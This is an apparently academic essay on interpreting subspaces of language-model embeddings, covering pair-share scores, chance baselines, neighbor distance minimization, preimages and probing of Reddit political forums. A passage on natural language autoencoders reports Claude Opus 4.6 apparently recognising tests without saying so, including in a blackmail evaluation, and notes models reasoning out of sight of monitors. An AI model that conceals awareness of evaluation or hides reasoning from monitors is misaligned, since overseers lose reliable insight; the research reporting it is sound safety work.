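A score for contrasts should use the difference between the two words. The simplest option is the distance between the projections, ‖p* − q*‖, which does not change when we subtract a mean. But it favours pairs whose words lie far apart in the full space, because these tend to be further apart in any subspace. Dividing by the full distance corrects for this:

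share = ‖p* − q*‖² / ‖p − q‖².

The share is the proportion of the pair's squared difference that lies in the subspace. It is 1 if the difference lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is orthogonal to the subspace. Suppose the embeddings of two words differ by (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) and the subspace consists of the first two coordinates. The squared difference is 0.25 in the subspace and 1.69 in the full space, so the share is about 15%.

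This formula assumes that the axes of the subspace have length 1 and are at right angles. In the Reddit method, training keeps the rotation only approximately orthogonal, so a researcher should first replace the kept axes with ones that meet both conditions exactly and span the same subspace. Standard software can do this in one step.

The share has weaknesses too. If two words lie very close together, random error may make up much of their difference. One remedy is to divide the comments into two random halves and compute the difference between the words separately in each, giving d₁ and d₂. The share then becomes

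(d₁* · d₂*) / (d₁ · d₂),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average in both the numerator and the denominator. In a single sample they can still push the result below 0 or above 1, which is a sign that the pair has too little data.

Outliers can also affect the share. If two words differ on coordinate 557 and that coordinate lies outside the subspace, the denominator grows and the share falls, whatever the words mean. Repeating the calculation with the coordinate set to zero in both embeddings shows how much the coordinate affects the share. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising all coordinates brought similarities closer to human judgements in almost all layers of the models they tested, but here too standardising has to come before the search.

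Hofmann and colleagues say in a footnote that they "tried other formulations and obtained similar results", but they do not show these results or describe the formulations. The similar results would remove much of the objection to the sum if one of the formulations was based on differences, but not if they all used lengths in some form, for example by adding squared lengths.

### The level to expect by chance

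A share of 3% sounds tiny, but for a small subspace it may be more than chance would produce. Imagine a subspace with k dimensions that points in a completely random direction in a space of d dimensions. A pair's squared difference is the sum of d squared coordinates, and no coordinate is favoured over another, so each contributes 1/d of the total on average. The subspace contains k of them, and the expected share is

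k/d.

For the 17-dimensional subspaces of 2013 to 2015, the chance level is 17/768, or 2.2%. It is 1.7% for 2016, 2.5% for 2018, and 0.8% for 2017 and 2019, when the search kept only six dimensions. A share of 2.5% would match chance in 2018 but be about three times the chance level in 2019. Comparing years therefore requires dividing each share by that year's chance level.

Individual pairs also vary around this average. With 17 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.75 percentage points, and a given pair's share exceeds 3.5% in about one random subspace in twenty. Among 972 pairs, we should expect about 49 to exceed 3.5% even if the subspace is random. The four highest pairs in any subspace will look high next to the average, so we should compare them with the four highest pairs in each of many random subspaces.

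Random subspaces are too lenient a baseline here, as they are for principal angles. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of some models, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance. A subspace that includes such a direction will have a high share for almost every pair of words, related or not.

The share for unrelated words is a better baseline. For two words drawn at random, the expected squared difference in the subspace, divided by that in the full space, equals the fraction of the word vectors' total variance that lies in the subspace. If this fraction is 10%, an antonym pair with a share of 8% is well above the 2.2% for a random subspace, but the subspace captures its contrast less well than it captures the differences between arbitrary words.

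Another baseline is to rerun the search with shuffled embeddings, the test proposed earlier for link prediction. If the same pairs stand out equally in the real and shuffled subspaces, the ranking reflects BERT and the search method rather than the politics of the forums.

### Testing whether the top pairs differ in kind

Even if the pairs with the highest shares are more moral than those with the lowest, word frequency could still explain the result, because it affects distances and directions as well as lengths. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) found that cosine similarity in BERT can overestimate or underestimate how similar two words are, depending on how often they occurred in the training data. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that in three older methods with fixed vectors, pairs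 of frequent words had the highest average similarity.

A pair may also consist of a common word and a rare one, such as "critical" and "uncritical". Part of the difference between their vectors then reflects frequency, so a subspace that encodes frequency would seem to capture the contrast in meaning. Word frequencies therefore need to match within pairs and between the groups of pairs being compared.

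For each top pair, the researcher can look for a control pair with the same part of speech, similar frequencies for both words and a similar number of word pieces. Frequency matters both in BERT's training data, where it affects a word's geometry, and on Reddit, where it affects how precisely the study can estimate the word's average. If the top pairs are still more moral than their controls, frequency is no longer a likely explanation.

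Comparing only the top and bottom 100 pairs leaves out the 772 in between. A regression on all 972 could estimate how the share changes with the morality rating while holding frequency, part of speech and concreteness constant. Repeating the analysis a thousand times, with the morality ratings reshuffled each time among pairs of similar frequency, would show how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the observed one.

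The hypothesis also needs testing on pairs that did not suggest it. If a researcher notices that many of the top pairs seem evaluative and then checks those same pairs against a rating scale, the check is not independent. It would be better to form the hypothesis on half of the pairs and test it on the other half. Closely related pairs should stay in the same half. For example, the Reddit study includes both "immoral"/"moral" and "immorality"/"morality", and finding the second pair at the top after seeing the first there adds little new evidence.

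Each additional rating scale raises the chance of a false positive. The affect ratings that Hofmann and colleagues used come from a dataset that rates valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and dominance separately. Adding concreteness and morality makes up to five scales for each of seven years, or up to 35 tests. At their significance threshold of .01, if the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result in 35 tests would be about 30%.

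The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about .0003. This is stricter than necessary, because results for the same words in different years are far from independent. Dividing each pair's share by the chance level for that year, then averaging over the years, would leave five tests and a threshold of .002. The number of tests should also include those for any scales, scores or lists of antonyms that the researcher tried and dropped.

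## Reading a subspace through the contexts that fall close together in it

The pair scores can only detect contrasts on the researcher's list. Another way to interpret a subspace is to take one word in one text, find other texts whose embeddings have nearly the same projection into the subspace, and look at what the texts have in common and how they differ. In the toy example with "boot", a statement and a question had the same projection, so the plane did not encode that difference.

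Huang and Hahn interpreted GPT-2 in this way, after using neighbor distance minimization to divide up its activations.

### Dividing the whole space into parts

The Reddit search keeps one subspace and drops the rest. Neighbor distance minimization assigns every dimension to one of several parts, each of which is a subspace at right angles to the others. After rotating the activations, it cuts their coordinates into blocks, one for each part. Training looks for the rotation that minimises

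(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, h*ₙ⁽ˢ⁾).

Here N is the number of activations, hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the piece of activation n in part s, and h*ₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is its nearest neighbour in that part. The search runs separately in each part, so a word may have different neighbours in different parts. The rotation matrix stays exactly orthogonal because training could otherwise bring neighbours together just by shrinking the space.

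Suppose a toy model stores the previous word in one coordinate and the topic in another (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Previous word | Topic | Original position | After a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the | law | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| B | the | sport | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| C | a | law | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| D | a | sport | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

If each original coordinate is a separate part, every text has a neighbour at distance zero in both parts, so the objective is 0. After the rotation it is 1.41, so training would favour the original axes. The rotation would also make the neighbours unreliable for interpreting a part, because texts A and D now coincide in the first coordinate though they share neither the previous word nor the topic.

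Huang and Hahn also offer a rough justification that does not depend on features excluding one another. The total correlation of the parts measures how much information they duplicate:

C = Σₛ H(part s) − H(whole space).

H is the entropy, which is higher when values are more spread out and harder to predict. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, and small nearest-neighbour distances within a part indicate that the part has low entropy. Reducing these distances should therefore make the parts more independent.

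Because the rotation alone does not determine the number of parts, the method starts with many small parts of equal size and merges some of them during training. It regularly estimates the mutual information of each pair, meaning how much knowing the position in one part reduces uncertainty about the position in the other. It divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions and merges pairs that exceed a threshold. Neighbours then have to be close in the merged part. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

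Huang and Hahn tried this on small artificial networks whose features they knew. One network held four groups of features in 12 dimensions, and the search began with six two-dimensional parts. Two pairs of parts scored .55 and .49, and all other pairs scored below .03. Merging each of those two pairs correctly produced four parts with one group each. In a larger network with 400 features in four groups, the search ended with five parts because the rotation got stuck before reaching the best solution. A part may therefore be left over from imperfect training even where a clean division exists.

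In real language models, the starting parts had at least 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn point out that a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, may occupy a much smaller subspace. The Reddit subspaces had 6 to 19 dimensions, so a search with these settings could at best have found a larger part that contained one of them.

### Preimages in GPT-2

To interpret the parts, Huang and Hahn adapted InversionView, which they developed with colleagues in 2024. This method interprets an activation through its preimage, the set of inputs for which the model computes roughly the same activation. A later component that receives only this activation cannot distinguish those inputs, so the information available to it is what the inputs share. For a subspace, the preimage is the set of inputs whose activations have roughly the same projection onto it.

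The original method trained a decoder to generate such inputs. Huang and Hahn instead searched about a million stored activations, which is simpler but can only find texts already in the collection. The activations came from 2,000 sequences of general text and 2,000 sequences written to a template for two well-studied tasks. In most cases, they counted an input as part of the preimage if its projection had a cosine similarity of at least .85 with the projection under study.

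One of their examples is an occurrence of the word "a". At a single layer of GPT-2 Small, four parts gave four different preimages:

| What the texts in the preimage shared | What the part appears to encode |
|---|---|
| The word "a" | Current token |
| The word "under" just before | Previous token |
| A position of around 118 in the text | Position |
| A discussion of licences or permission | Topic |

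The four parts played the same roles for other words. The first, for example, always encoded the current token. This consistency lets a researcher name a whole part as a variable, such as "previous token", and not just label one location in it with a value, such as "under".

The meaning of some other parts depended on whether the text contained a certain pattern, and Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for some of the small parts. They suggest that the rotation may have needed more training, or that meaningful subspaces may not be exactly at right angles to each other. The model may also use intermediate variables that are hard to recognise from its inputs.

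A fixed similarity threshold also makes subspaces of different dimensions hard to compare. If directions were spread evenly, about 7,700 of a million stored activations would pass a threshold of .85 in a six-dimensional subspace, but only about 4 would pass in 17 dimensions. Real activations are not spread evenly, and a large component common to all of them can push almost every pair above the threshold. It is therefore safer to subtract the mean first and inspect a fixed number of nearest neighbours, such as 50, along with their similarities.

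Cosine similarity also ignores length. A text that mentions permission in passing and one entirely about permission may have projections that point in the same direction but differ in length. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that they assume directions carry the meaning, which may not always be true.

### Whether each part holds one kind of information

Interpreting preimages takes a lot of judgement, so Huang and Hahn also used subspace patching, although researchers dispute whether patching can mislead. Huang and Hahn chose two tasks for which earlier work had identified the steps GPT-2 goes through. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the other, it completes a range of years with a later year.

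For each step, they patched one part at a time with activations from an input that differed in only one piece of information, such as the previous token or the position of the subject. If one part holds that information, patching it should change the output much more than patching any other part.

They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For effects x₁ to x_S on S parts, it is

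G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ xᵢ).

G is 0 when four parts have equal effects. If patching one of the four has an effect of 1 and patching the others has none, G is 6/8 = .75, and with more parts the maximum approaches 1. Huang and Hahn judged from examples of such distributions that values above .6 meant the effect was mainly in one part.

They computed G for the raw effects, for the effects divided by each part's number of dimensions, and for the effects divided by each part's variance. Each column below averages the five tests for one version of the score, except the last, which gives the overall average.

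| How the space was divided | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | .35 | .13 | .14 | .21 |
| PCA, highest-variance directions in the smallest part | .42 | .28 | .42 | .38 |
| PCA, lowest-variance directions in the smallest part | .40 | .28 | .28 | .32 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | .68 | .42 | .59 | .56 |
| Neighbor distance minimization | .69 | .71 | .74 | .71 |

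Neighbor distance minimization scores much better overall than the clustered features, but the two barely differ on raw effects. Both methods concentrated the information in a few parts. With the clusters, these tended to be the large parts, which we would expect to have larger effects anyway. With neighbor distance minimization, the effect was still concentrated after adjusting for size, which is the method's real advantage.

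The .71 may also be somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn report the settings that performed best. They chose the partition by its results on these tests, then used the same partition for the preimages. Scores also varied between tests. The previous token was highly concentrated, with scores of .89 to .90, while the raw score for the subject's name was only .50.

No equally detailed account of the steps was available for larger models, so Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B texts that contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, one text stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later had to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It could copy "Literature" from the text or answer "Physics" from its training.

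They prepared two altered versions of each text. In the first, a made-up name replaced Planck's in both places, so the model had no stored knowledge to draw on. In the second, the made-up name replaced only the first mention, so the false statement no longer concerned Planck. They then patched one part at a time with activations from either version and averaged the results over more than 500 texts for each model.

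Without patching, Qwen copied the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional part from the first version raised this to 100%, while patching the same part from the second version did not change how often Qwen answered from stored knowledge. That part therefore seems to matter for stored knowledge but not for copying. A 64-dimensional part showed the opposite. When Huang and Hahn divided the space by the simpler methods, the two kinds of patching typically affected the same parts.

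This is good evidence that the division reflects something in these models, although Huang and Hahn warn that the detailed mechanisms remain unknown. The preimages also revealed a difference between two of Qwen's parts that patching alone had not shown. Both parts held stored knowledge, but one concerned the name or phrase at the current position and the other could concern a name from earlier in the text.

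### One direction, different meanings in different corpora

A convincing preimage may reflect the corpus as much as the subspace. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a direction in BERT's embedding space could seem to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. This happened with single neurons and with directions that combined several neurons. They attributed the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to common datasets covering only a narrow range of English.

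A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one coordinate measures how much a text concerns money and another how far it is a complaint, and the direction under study is (0.6, 0.8). The numbers are again invented:

| Corpus | Text | Money | Complaint | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | The central bank raised interest rates. | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Financial news | The firm appointed a new director. | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
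| Hotel reviews | The room was filthy and the staff were rude. | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hotel reviews | There was a lovely view from the balcony. | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

A researcher with only the financial news would conclude that the direction encodes money, and one with only the hotel reviews would conclude that it encodes complaints, since each reading fits all the examples available to that researcher. Searching both corpora together shows that neither reading is adequate, because the passages about interest rates and the filthy room lie close together.

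The Reddit subspace carries the same risk because all its texts come from political forums, so any neighbours a researcher finds there will share political content. If the subspace really encodes hostility, hostile comments about immigrants might cluster together and look like an ideological camp. Projecting hotel reviews, novels and sports reports into the same subspace would help distinguish hostility from ideology. If rude reviews fell among the hostile comments, "hostility" would be a better name for the subspace than "ideology".

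Conversely, a direction that seems to mix unrelated things may have a single broader meaning. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an often-cited neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, reinterpreted it as a neuron for pointed objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model had one main meaning.

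Cammarata's preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this is not comparable with the 1.7%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can be guaranteed complete, since a neuron may play a further role in combination with others.

Cases where the neuron stays inactive are as informative as those where it activates, because a broader name is useful only if it excludes something. If we rename the direction in the example above "unwelcome news", a report of falling interest rates should have a much shorter projection than a report of rising ones. If both have a projection of about 6, the new name is wrong.

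Looking only at the strongest examples causes a similar problem within a single corpus. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature in a small model that researchers took to mean "God". Such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. A name that fits only the ten closest neighbours does not describe the whole subspace, so a researcher should draw texts at random from the whole preimage, including some that only just pass the threshold, and also look at some that just miss it.

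### Blind tests with an intruder

People are good at finding something in common among any handful of texts, especially when they expect a certain answer. An intruder test guards against this. The researcher shows a judge five texts, four that lie close together in the subspace and one that lies far away, and the judge picks the odd one out without knowing the projections or the name proposed for the subspace.

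A judge who guesses has a one in five chance of being right in each round. Over 20 independent rounds, that judge would average four correct answers and would get eight or more about 3% of the time. Eight correct answers are therefore reasonable evidence that the neighbours share something a reader can recognise.

The choice of intruder determines what the test measures. If four comments about immigrants come from the same thread and the fifth comes from another, the judge can pick out the fifth by its topic. All five should contain the same word, have similar lengths and come from different threads. Ideally, the intruder is also no further from the other four in the orthogonal complement than they are from one another, so that it differs from them mainly in what the subspace encodes.

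As a baseline, the researcher should also run the test on random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Random subspaces roughly preserve distances, so texts that are close in one will often be similar in the full space, and a judge may find the intruder from this general similarity. If judges do equally well on the random subspaces, the subspace being studied has not isolated anything in particular.

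Passing the test shows that the neighbours have something in common but not that the researcher has named it correctly. A second judge can check the name by using it to predict which new texts will lie near the original four. These texts should come from several corpora, including at least one that the researcher did not use to choose the name.

### Descriptions written by language models

Reading neighbours by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models for it. In the older approach, a model reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature and writes a description. Researchers can score the description by having another model use it to predict where the feature is active in new texts. A high score alone is not enough, because descriptions for Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained GPT-2 also scored well.

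A newer approach, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns an activation directly into text. It starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word's embedding in its prompt and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activation.

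The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of about .3 to .4. Further training raised it to between .6 and .8 in three Claude models.

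The two copies could develop a private code, so a description could allow accurate reconstruction without being accurate itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, some early runs that skipped the training on summaries degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose.

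The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training hardly reduced the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by checking statements about the input text, where the truth is known. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Deleting a true statement typically harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual statements.

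These checks do not cover statements about what a model is "thinking", because there is usually no text to compare them with. Some of these statements have held up when researchers tested their consequences. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

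In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits in the description to mice, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The couplet then ended differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". So the description captured something the model used, but not precisely enough to control the result every time.

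They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. Descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. Making the tests more realistic generally lowered this percentage. But on one evaluation, in which a model can blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript and could easily have missed the relevant ones. They recommend using the percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

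Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer direct questions about activations and found that simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. A question also suggests an answer, so a model asked whether an activation represents a Russian speaker may guess that it does. An unprompted reference to Russian is harder to explain as a guess.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. Its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is pursuing them partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less complete guide.

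These descriptions are also of limited use for interpreting a small subspace because they describe the whole activation. If a subspace contains 2% of the variance, omitting everything in it lowers the overall score by at most .02. A researcher should therefore project h, ĥ and h̄ into the subspace and compute the score there. If that score is close to zero, the description contains almost nothing about the subspace, even if it reads well.

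If the score is high enough, the experiment with the couplet suggests a more direct test. The researcher can change one element of a description, such as "criminals" to "victims", rebuild both versions, and measure what share of the squared difference between them lies in the subspace. This is the same measure used for word pairs, applied to whole descriptions, and it needs the same comparison with unrelated edits.

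## Indexical probing: testing whether a subspace separates groups of speakers

An indexical probe tests whether the language a subspace captures also identifies the people who use it. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the ideological subspace separates a left-wing forum from a right-wing one. It separated them very well until 2016 and much less well afterwards. They attribute the decline to Donald Trump's effect on political debate. Other explanations are possible, partly because the test compared only two forums at a time.

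### Telling r/socialism from r/conservatives

Hofmann and colleagues chose r/socialism and r/conservatives, two of the largest subreddits in their data. For each term they had used to train the search, they projected its average embedding in each subreddit into the subspace and plotted the points along the directions of greatest variation. The two subreddits formed distinct clusters, which became less pronounced after 2016. Plots of the full space and of the orthogonal complement showed no strong clusters.

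A plot of two directions can miss a difference that lies along a third, so they also trained a classifier. For each year, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on 60% of the embeddings to predict which forum an embedding came from. They tested it on another 20%. The remaining 20% would normally be used to choose settings, but they had none to choose, so they used it as a second test set. Guessing gives an accuracy of about .5.

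| Year | Dimensions in subspace | Subspace | Full space | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 17 | .946 | .887 | .700 |
| 2014 | 17 | .954 | .842 | .750 |
| 2015 | 17 | .925 | .850 | .754 |
| 2016 | 13 | .904 | .792 | .717 |
| 2017 | 6 | .783 | .779 | .746 |
| 2018 | 19 | .625 | .817 | .775 |
| 2019 | 6 | .621 | .838 | .842 |
| Mean | | .823 | .829 | .755 |

From 2013 to 2016, the classifier was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate in the subspace than in the full space. In 2017 the two accuracies were about equal, and in the last two years accuracy was around 20 points lower in the subspace. On the second test set for 2019, accuracy in the subspace was .504, no better than guessing.

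In their conference slides, Hofmann and colleagues give the 2013 figures and conclude that the subspace contains ideological information "in distilled form". That conclusion fits the first four years, but over all seven years the subspace had no advantage.

### Did Trump replace left and right?

Hofmann and colleagues noticed that the decline coincided with the start of Trump's presidency. They made the same plots for the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald and for r/AntiTrumpAlliance, and found that the two separated in the subspace after 2016. They conclude that the main divide had moved from left versus right to pro-Trump versus anti-Trump, and cite earlier research that found Trump hard to place on the left–right spectrum. They report similar results with r/communism and r/Republican for the left–right comparison, and with r/trump and r/Impeach_Trump for the pro-Trump versus anti-Trump comparison.

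The classifier results support part of this explanation. Accuracy in the full space was about as high in 2019 as in 2014, and accuracy in the complement rose. If socialists and conservatives had simply begun to write more alike, accuracy should have fallen in every space. The two forums still differed, so it seems the search had stopped selecting the directions that separated them. The small size of the 2017 and 2019 subspaces cannot be the whole reason, because the 2018 subspace had 19 dimensions and did no better than the one for 2019.

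It is less clear why the search selected other directions. The evidence for the Trump divide consists of plots, without classifier accuracies, and Hofmann and colleagues describe the separation only for the years after 2016, so we cannot tell whether that separation grew as the other one faded. The network also grew from 108 forums to 412, which increased the number of possible pairs from 5,778 to 84,666, so separating any particular pair mattered less for the search. Finally, each year's results come from a single chosen model, and another random seed might have produced a different subspace.

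Party is another candidate for the new main divide. Cirulli and colleagues found that, in a network of forums linked by shared users, the average distance between Democratic and Conservative forums rose from 2015 to a peak in 2016, while some far-left forums remained in a separate cluster. A search on such a network might become better at separating Democrats from Republicans and worse at separating socialists from conservatives. It could then separate r/The_Donald from r/AntiTrumpAlliance even if the main divide were still party rather than Trump.

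Cirulli and colleagues did find a split over Trump on the right. In 2016, r/The_Donald clustered with far-right forums and others that Reddit later banned. A separate conservative cluster included the forum for John Kasich, who ran against Trump in that year's Republican primaries. This gives some support to the Trump explanation and suggests that both divides mattered.

Their results also complicate the search's assumption that forums far apart in the network use language differently. As Democratic and Conservative forums moved apart in the network, their vocabulary became more similar. The distance between their word-frequency vectors fell from about .8 to .7 during the election cycle, and comparisons with randomly assembled groups of the same size indicated that the drop was not just chance. Cirulli and colleagues think the likely reason is the forums' shared focus on the election.

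### How far a term spreads across the forums

The classifier combines all the terms, but some terms divide the forums more than others. To compare them, Hofmann and colleagues measured each term's dispersion, the average distance of its projected embeddings from their centre:

D = (1/n) Σᵤ ‖xᵤ − x̄‖,

where xᵤ is the term's projected embedding in forum u and x̄ is the average over all n forums. This is the spread that went together with better link predictions for terms such as "lgbt". "Abortion" also scored high on both dispersion and link prediction, as one would expect, but so did "protesters" and "social security", which had received less attention from researchers.

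Dispersion has the advantage of using every forum, and it can suggest terms that deserve a closer look. However, a widely dispersed term need not divide left from right. Suppose that two left-wing forums are both at −2 on a line and two right-wing forums are both at 2. The dispersion is 2. If each camp instead has one forum at −2 and one at 2, the dispersion is still 2, but the camps do not differ at all. Rare terms also tend to be more dispersed, because their averages are noisier.

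A better measure of political division is the share of the spread that lies between the camps:

B = (average squared distance of each forum's camp average from x̄) / (average squared distance of each forum from x̄).

B is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Unlike D, it requires political labels for at least some of the forums.

### What the small size contributes

The full space contains the subspace, so a linear classifier can also draw in the full space any boundary it can draw in the subspace. With unlimited training data, it would never do worse in the full space. The subspace's lead from 2013 to 2016 must therefore come from limited training data.

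Hofmann and colleagues do not state how many examples they used, but all the accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, allowing for rounding (.946, for example, is 227/240). This suggests a test set of 240 embeddings. Since the test set is 20% of the data, there were probably 1,200 embeddings in all, which matches the 600 training terms in each of two forums. The classifier would then have had 720 training examples for the 768 dimensions of the full space.

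With so few examples, a linear classifier can fit any labels perfectly. A straight line can separate any three points in a plane, however we label them, as long as they do not all lie on one line. The same is true of d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions, and here there are only 720 points in 768 dimensions. The classifier can therefore fit accidental differences between the training examples as easily as real ones. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem, but its best strength depends on the number of dimensions, and Hofmann and colleagues did not tune any settings.

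A simplified model shows how much extra dimensions can hurt. Assume that the embeddings from each forum scatter equally in all directions around the forum's average, and that the classifier assigns each new embedding to the nearer of the two averages it has estimated. Its accuracy is then approximately

Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 4k/n))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, δ is the true distance between the forum averages (in units of the standard deviation along any one direction), k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training examples. With k = 17 and n = 720, a distance of about 3.23 gives the observed accuracy of .946. Adding 751 dimensions that contain no information about the forums lowers the accuracy to .913. Useless dimensions could explain more than half of the gap between .946 and the .887 observed in the full space. The model is too simple to give an exact share,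 since real embeddings do not scatter equally in all directions and logistic regression works differently.

The subspace should instead be compared with others of the same size. Random subspaces are the easiest to produce, but they are a weak baseline. Under the same assumptions, a random 17-dimensional subspace would retain only 17/768 of the squared distance between the forums, and the classifier's accuracy would be about .58.

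PCA provides a harder test. It would probably find differences between terms if run on the raw embeddings, because "abortion" and "social security" differ much more from each other than two forums' uses of either term do. The researcher should therefore subtract each term's average over all forums before running PCA or training any of the classifiers. The first 17 directions then capture the most variation in how forums use the same terms. If the classifier is about as accurate with these directions as with the ideological subspace, the graph search has added little.

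### What the complement still contains

Hofmann and colleagues wanted the subspace to contain all the ideological information and the complement to contain only irrelevant information, but if the classifier measures ideology, the complement also contains a good deal of it. Even in 2013, its worst year, the classifier identified 168 of 240 test embeddings correctly from the complement. Guessing would give about 120, with a standard deviation of about 8.

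The figures do not support a complete separation, even if the classifier detects the two forums' writing habits in the complement rather than their politics. It could be detecting those habits in the subspace too, and then .946 would not show that the subspace is ideological.

The search can leave ideological information in the complement. The sparsity penalty removes coordinates that contribute too little to link prediction, and a coordinate may contribute little because others already supply similar information. To remove the ideological information from the complement, training would have to penalise any that remained there.

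Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, used a penalty of this kind to separate denotation, what a phrase refers to, from connotation, which they represented by the party of the people who use it. They started from word2vec vectors and trained a network for each kind of meaning. For speeches in the US Congress, the denotation network had to preserve information about the policy topic while preventing a classifier from predicting the speaker's party. The connotation network had to do the opposite. A further loss required the two outputs together to reconstruct the original vector, so that neither network could keep only what the classifiers needed.

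They measured the result by the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that had the same label as the word itself. For strongly partisan words, the results were:

| Space | Neighbours with the same party | Neighbours with the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .76 | .35 |
| Denotation | .59 | .53 |
| Connotation | .98 | .07 |

The phrases "estate tax" and "death tax", which refer to the same tax, had a cosine similarity of .89 in the original space, .97 in the denotation space and .05 in the connotation space. But for "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the pair in the paper's title, similarity fell in the denotation space and rose in the connotation space, the opposite of what was intended. In a version trained on partisan news without topic labels, ten of the eleven pairs in each space changed as intended, including this one.

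The separation evidently also removed some of the meaning needed to find relevant documents. When Webson and colleagues used the denotation vectors from the news version in a search engine, the results came from a more balanced mix of left-wing and right-wing sources. However, in a check of ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top ten fell from .78 to .37.

They also found that the strength of the classifier matters. When they trained the networks against a one-layer classifier, a four-layer classifier could still predict the labels as well as if no separation had taken place. So even if logistic regression had scored .5 on the complement of the Reddit subspace, a more powerful classifier might have found political information there.

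Party labels make it clear what the two spaces should contain, but they also fix the divide in advance. A method trained to separate Democrats from Republicans would not detect that another conflict had become more important. The Reddit search could in principle detect this, but showing that it did requires a better test than comparing two forums.

### Ideology or the habits of two forums

r/socialism and r/conservatives differ in their politics, but also in their regular users, moderators, rules and probably writing habits. If these habits shift the embeddings of most terms in a similar way, the classifier can use the shift to recognise the forum, since its test set contained new terms but no new forums. The similar results for r/communism and r/Republican do not rule this out, because those two forums must have their own habits as well. Training the classifier on one pair and testing it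 on the other would be a quick check.

This problem can be serious with news articles. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, trained BERT to classify articles as left, centre or right. They tested it on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets and removed author and outlet names from the text. When the training data included other articles from the same 12 outlets, BERT was right 79.83% of the time. When it included only other outlets, accuracy on the same test articles fell to 36.75%, below the 41.67% from always choosing the most common label.

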